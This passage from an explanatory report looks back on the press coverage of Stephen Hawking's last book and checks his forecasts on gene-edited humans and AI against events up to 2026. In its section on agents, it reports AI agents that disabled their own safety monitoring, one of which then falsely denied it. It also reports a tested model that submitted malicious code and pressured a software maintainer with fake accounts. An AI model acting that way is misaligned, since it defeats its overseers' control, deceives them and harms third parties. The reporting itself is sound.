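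| KHOU | AI and superhumans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Associated Press | Threats to science and education | No | No | Environmental only |
| Nicholls | God, aliens and time travel | No | No | No |
| Business Insider India | AI | Yes | No | Nuclear weapons, in passing |

Nicholls did not mention the book's warnings about AI, and Business Insider left out the superhumans. Only Stanley-Becker covered all three kinds of danger, and he also wrote about God and asteroids.

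None of the three reports on AI in the table quoted anyone who disagreed with Hawking about it. In December 2014 the BBC had presented his warning alongside Carpenter's more hopeful view and then reported Medlock's doubts. In 2018 the scepticism was about gene editing, perhaps because the AI warning was familiar by then and the superhumans seemed new. A columnist in The Washington Times (2018) accepted the warning ("Point taken") and told readers that artificially intelligent beings would "soon rule", although Hawking predicted that computers would probably overtake humans within a hundred years.

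Some reviewers had other reservations. The science writer Michael Brooks found Hawking's observations on AI "curiously prosaic", in a review that Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quoted that December. His complaint was that they were flat, not that they were wrong. The New Statesman reviewer couldn't tell where Hawking's words ended and those of his family and colleagues began. In *‘Brief Answers to the Big Questions’ Is Stephen Hawking’s Parting Gift*, for the American broadcaster NPR, Gleiser (2018) drew attention to Hawking's faith that science could solve humanity's biggest problems, which is easy to miss in the headlines about destruction.

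### The BBC's interview and its reading of the book

The BBC covered the book on PM, Radio 4's early-evening news programme. The item appears in *Cosmology*, a BBC online list of items on that subject, with a date of 18 October 2018 and a length of five minutes and fifteen seconds. According to the one-line description, Lucy Hawking talked about losing her father and about the big questions in his new book. The entry doesn't list those questions, so it is unclear whether AI or superhumans came up.

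No recording or transcript of the interview has turned up, and neither has any other BBC item on the book from that month, whether online, on Newsround or from the Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese services. The BBC may well have published some, because the surviving copy of its topic page on Hawking goes back only to 31 October 2018 and lacks headlines for its text stories. But the known reports that October of Hawking's forecast about superhumans came from the Sunday Times and the outlets that followed it. The BBC had reported a version of the forecast in 1999.

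Some of the BBC's own wording probably reached the public that week under Hawking's name. KHOU quoted him as writing, "I fear the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans." This was the BBC reporter's paraphrase from 2014, which the book had apparently reused, and it was now reported as a new warning.

Radio 4 gave the book much more time in the new year, when it was Book of the Week. Katrin Williams abridged it into five parts. The actor Anton Lesser read Hawking's text, and Lucy Hawking read her own afterword. The BBC's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions by Stephen Hawking (Omnibus)* (2019) describes the subjects as the Big Bang, AI, and science and religion. It doesn't mention superhumans, though Williams may have kept the passage about them. Radio 4 Extra broadcast all five parts together on 6 January 2019 and repeated them in June 2023.

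*Radio review* (Church Times, 2019) recommended the New Year's Day episode to anyone who needed some Hawking for a sermon. It objected to his attitude to religion, in which faith could only be "an admission of frailty", and picked out his remark that "even people as tough as the Vikings" had believed in God. Judging from the Radio 4 extracts, a writer in British Wildlife concluded that the book had no question-and-answer format and that the answers were not at all brief. The printed book does contain short questions and answers, so Williams may have cut them to fit.

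## How the predictions have fared, November 2018 to December 2026

The first test of Hawking's forecast about edited humans came within six weeks of the book's publication. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review reported, citing entries in a Chinese clinical trial registry, that a scientist in Shenzhen was editing human embryos to start pregnancies. The same day, the scientist, He Jiankui, announced on YouTube that a woman had already given birth to twins from edited embryos.

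### The first edited babies

He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He fertilised the women's eggs in the laboratory and used CRISPR-Cas9 to disable a gene called CCR5, which codes for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A few people naturally carry a mutation in this gene that may make them resistant to the virus. The edits created new mutations rather than copying that one, and they only partly worked. By his own account, the twins had working copies of the gene as well as altered ones. Some forms of HIV also enter cells by another route, so it was unclear how much protection the girls had gained.

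Hawking expected people to start by correcting single-gene diseases, and thought some would go on to improve their resistance to disease even if the law forbade it. He Jiankui skipped the first stage and tried to give twins who had no genetic disease a resistance that most people lack.

In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. According to *Human genome editing*, the court found that he and two colleagues had knowingly broken Chinese regulations. China's rules on genome editing had mostly been low-level administrative regulations, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* explains, and the scandal pushed legislators to put them into law. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a new article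 of the Civil Code, adopted in May 2020, which forbids research on human genes and embryos that endangers health or violates ethics. An amendment to the criminal law followed in March 2021, with prison terms of up to seven years. Laboratory research on embryos is still legal under certain conditions, according to *An ethical framework for human genomic enhancement in China*.

Hawking was therefore right that somebody would give in to temptation. Willmann had told Live Science that people could hardly break such laws without the world noticing, but the world learned of this case only after the twins were born. A third edited child was born in 2019, but Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* identifies no other case in which edited embryos led to births. One known offender in eight years suggests that the laws, or the difficulty of the work, have deterred people better than Hawking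 expected.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

More than seventy countries ban germline editing. For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a rider to its yearly spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any clinical study of edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes several startups that want such rules changed or might work in countries with looser ones.

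Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. But Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, launched a successor, Origin Genomics. In May, *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) reported that Origin and a third company, Preventive, were still pursuing the idea. By September, Origin was testing its method on cells in New York, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). The company hopes to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

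Gene-editing tools have improved since 2018. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which some of their colleagues feared could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). According to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026), they used a newer technique, base editing. It rewrites DNA without cutting through both strands, which leaves less for the cell to repair wrongly.

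It is still hard to check whether an embryo has been edited correctly. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and if the editor has changed some cells and not others, as happened with the twins, those few may look perfect even though others are not. A 2020 report by the American science and medicine academies and the Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a test that could rule this out before pregnancy. In May 2025 three organisations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. According to Undark, their editorial estimated that it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. It also warned that enhancement for a privileged few could create a new branch of human evolution, which is close to what Hawking had predicted.

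There is also little medical demand for embryo editing. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease, and a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. Max Berry, a co-founder of the company Nucleostream, gave a talk in Berkeley, California, in June 2025. He described germline modification on a slide as "only for enhancement" and said that nearly everyone in the room wanted a smarter baby.

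A room full of enthusiasts is weak evidence about parents in general, and Rees's closed sperm bank still suggests that most would not be interested. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, thinks most people who used editing would do so reluctantly. A parent who has suffered racial discrimination, for example, might feel obliged to change a child's skin colour. If Hurlbut is right, demand could start weak and still grow, because each family that used editing would put pressure on others.

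### Why intelligence is much harder to edit

With a single-gene disease, scientists know what to change and roughly what the change will do. Doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby born in 2024 with a rare, potentially fatal metabolic disorder by changing one letter of the DNA in his liver cells. The correction did not reach his reproductive cells, so he will not pass it on.

No single letter of DNA controls intelligence. The largest study yet of intelligence and common genetic variants, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), analysed data on 490,700 people and found 620 separate variants linked to test scores. Common variants together, including those too weak to identify individually, accounted for about 16 per cent of the differences in scores. The figure was somewhat higher among people who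 had taken the test, because the study estimated scores for many who had not. Twin and sibling studies put the whole contribution of genes at 60 to 80 per cent, so even a study of this size leaves much of the genetic contribution unexplained.

A single variant linked to a complex trait usually shifts it by less than about 1 per cent of a standard deviation, according to *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025). On an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, that is less than about 0.15 of a point. Raising a child's IQ by 15 points would then take at least a hundred edits, even if every one worked as intended.

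The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of edits, just as Hawking's small yearly risks add up over time. The lowest error rate Undark mentions for a newer method, in ordinary body cells, is under one unwanted insertion or deletion per 500 edits. At exactly one in 500, the chance of at least one such error is 0.2 per cent for a single edit and about 18 per cent (1 - 0.998^100) for a hundred.

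Many of the edits would probably do less than expected. Most of the known variants have not been shown to cause anything, and may only sit near the ones that do. Family background also distorts the figures. Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, studied 4,968 children and their parents' genes. A genetic score for cognitive ability predicted a child's IQ less strongly after they allowed for the parents' scores. Some of the original link therefore reflected things that editing the child's DNA would not change, such as the home the parents provided or how couples pair up.

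Rare variants can have much larger effects, from about a quarter of a standard deviation to one standard deviation. But in all 26 genes that van den Berg and colleagues identified, the rare variants lowered scores. Repairing one might help a person who carries it, but most people don't carry any. Cholesterol is different because a few people carry rare variants that strongly protect them. Visscher and colleagues calculate that five edits could in theory lower LDL, the harmful kind, by about five standard deviations.

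None of this rules out Hawking's forecast, which gave people until the end of the century. Visscher and colleagues think that editing tens or hundreds of disease variants at once might become technically possible in about thirty years, and that large changes in intelligence are conceivable later. They also warn that a variant that improves one trait may damage another. Hawking was "sure" that people would learn to modify intelligence, but the evidence doesn't justify that certainty.

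Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which organised the meeting where Berry spoke. He wants more intelligent children because he thinks AI will probably destroy the world, and he hopes that a cleverer generation might prevent it. His reason is close to Hawking's wish to keep biological systems ahead of electronic ones. It is a poor plan because it would take too long. If the technique arrived in 2055, the first children to benefit would grow up in the 2070s, and AI companies are working to much shorter deadlines.

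### AI that helps to build AI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in September 2026 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Hawking argued that the turning point would come when AI became better than people at designing AI and could improve itself without their help. That has not happened, but AI already does part of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finished research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People still assigned the tasks, and in October the agents completed 46 per cent of them without help, up from 23 per cent in March. They did well at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) and badly at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent).

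There is now also some evidence for the acceleration that Hawking assumed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used OpenAI's records of how well its models predict unseen text from the company's own code. METR calculated that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Hawking's theory predicts something like this. But the calculation doesn't show how much of the speed-up came from AI's own research and how much from people's ideas or bigger computers, and less than a year of data can't show that it will last. Still, no comparable evidence existed in 2014, when Ganascia said that Hawking had no evidence.

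### Agents that got round their instructions

The danger Hawking described also requires an AI whose goals differ from people's. Several cases from 2026 show such a difference on a small scale. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might only have been too persistent, but had no explanation it found satisfactory.

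In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a model made by the company Anthropic submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reported that no harm resulted. The testers had left the model's internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off, so the case is better evidence of what the model would do without those safeguards than of what an ordinary user would encounter.

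These cases fit Hawking's remark about competence better than his worry about machines with a will of their own, because the agents were doing assigned jobs and went too far. No superintelligence exists, so nobody has lost control of one, and extinction, which made the headlines in 2014, remains a prediction. METR agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. This is only temporarily reassuring, since the companies are working to make their models more capable.

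Some of the people building these systems now want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law that would require outside testing and let governments block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. The wait would directly slow the process that Hawking feared. In the earlier example, ten ever-faster redesigns took just under two years. With nine waits of 90 days between them, they would take a little over four. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His objection is a reason to examine who would benefit from the law, but it does not bear on whether the danger is real.

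Other researchers find the argument that AI could cause human extinction weak. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that AI progress will accelerate. He argues that good ideas usually become harder to find, and that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. His evidence includes Moore's Law, on which Hawking had relied. Keeping chips improving at the same rate takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. METR's figures count against him so far, but one fast year cannot settle whether growth will be sustained over many rounds of improvement, which is the claim he disputes.

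The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the last step instead. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that nobody would give real power to a system that had not first proved reliable in less important work, and that a machine that took its goal too literally would fail long before then. This is a good reply to Bostrom's paperclip example. But it depends on companies testing carefully and on the tests revealing how a system will behave later, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring were already in use inside the company.

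### How the press reuses the warnings

Interest in ChatGPT brought Hawking's old quotations a new audience. Amid the excitement over AI, the Argentine newspaper La Nación repeated his sentence about the end of the human race but dated the BBC interview to 2012. Hawking gave it in December 2014, so the error makes his warning seem two years earlier than it was.

The claims added to Hawking's in October 2018 have lasted too. In 2026 BGR's *5 Ways Stephen Hawking Predicted The End Of The World Would Happen* quoted his line about goal alignment accurately, but credited him with predicting that the wealthy would find a way to improve themselves and their children. That idea came from the Sunday Times article printed beside his extract. BGR then imagined improved and unimproved humans fighting each other, an idea it took from "countless sci-fi stories", not Hawking. It also said he "probably knew"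 the AI boom wasn't far off, although in his book he had allowed a hundred years for computers to overtake people.
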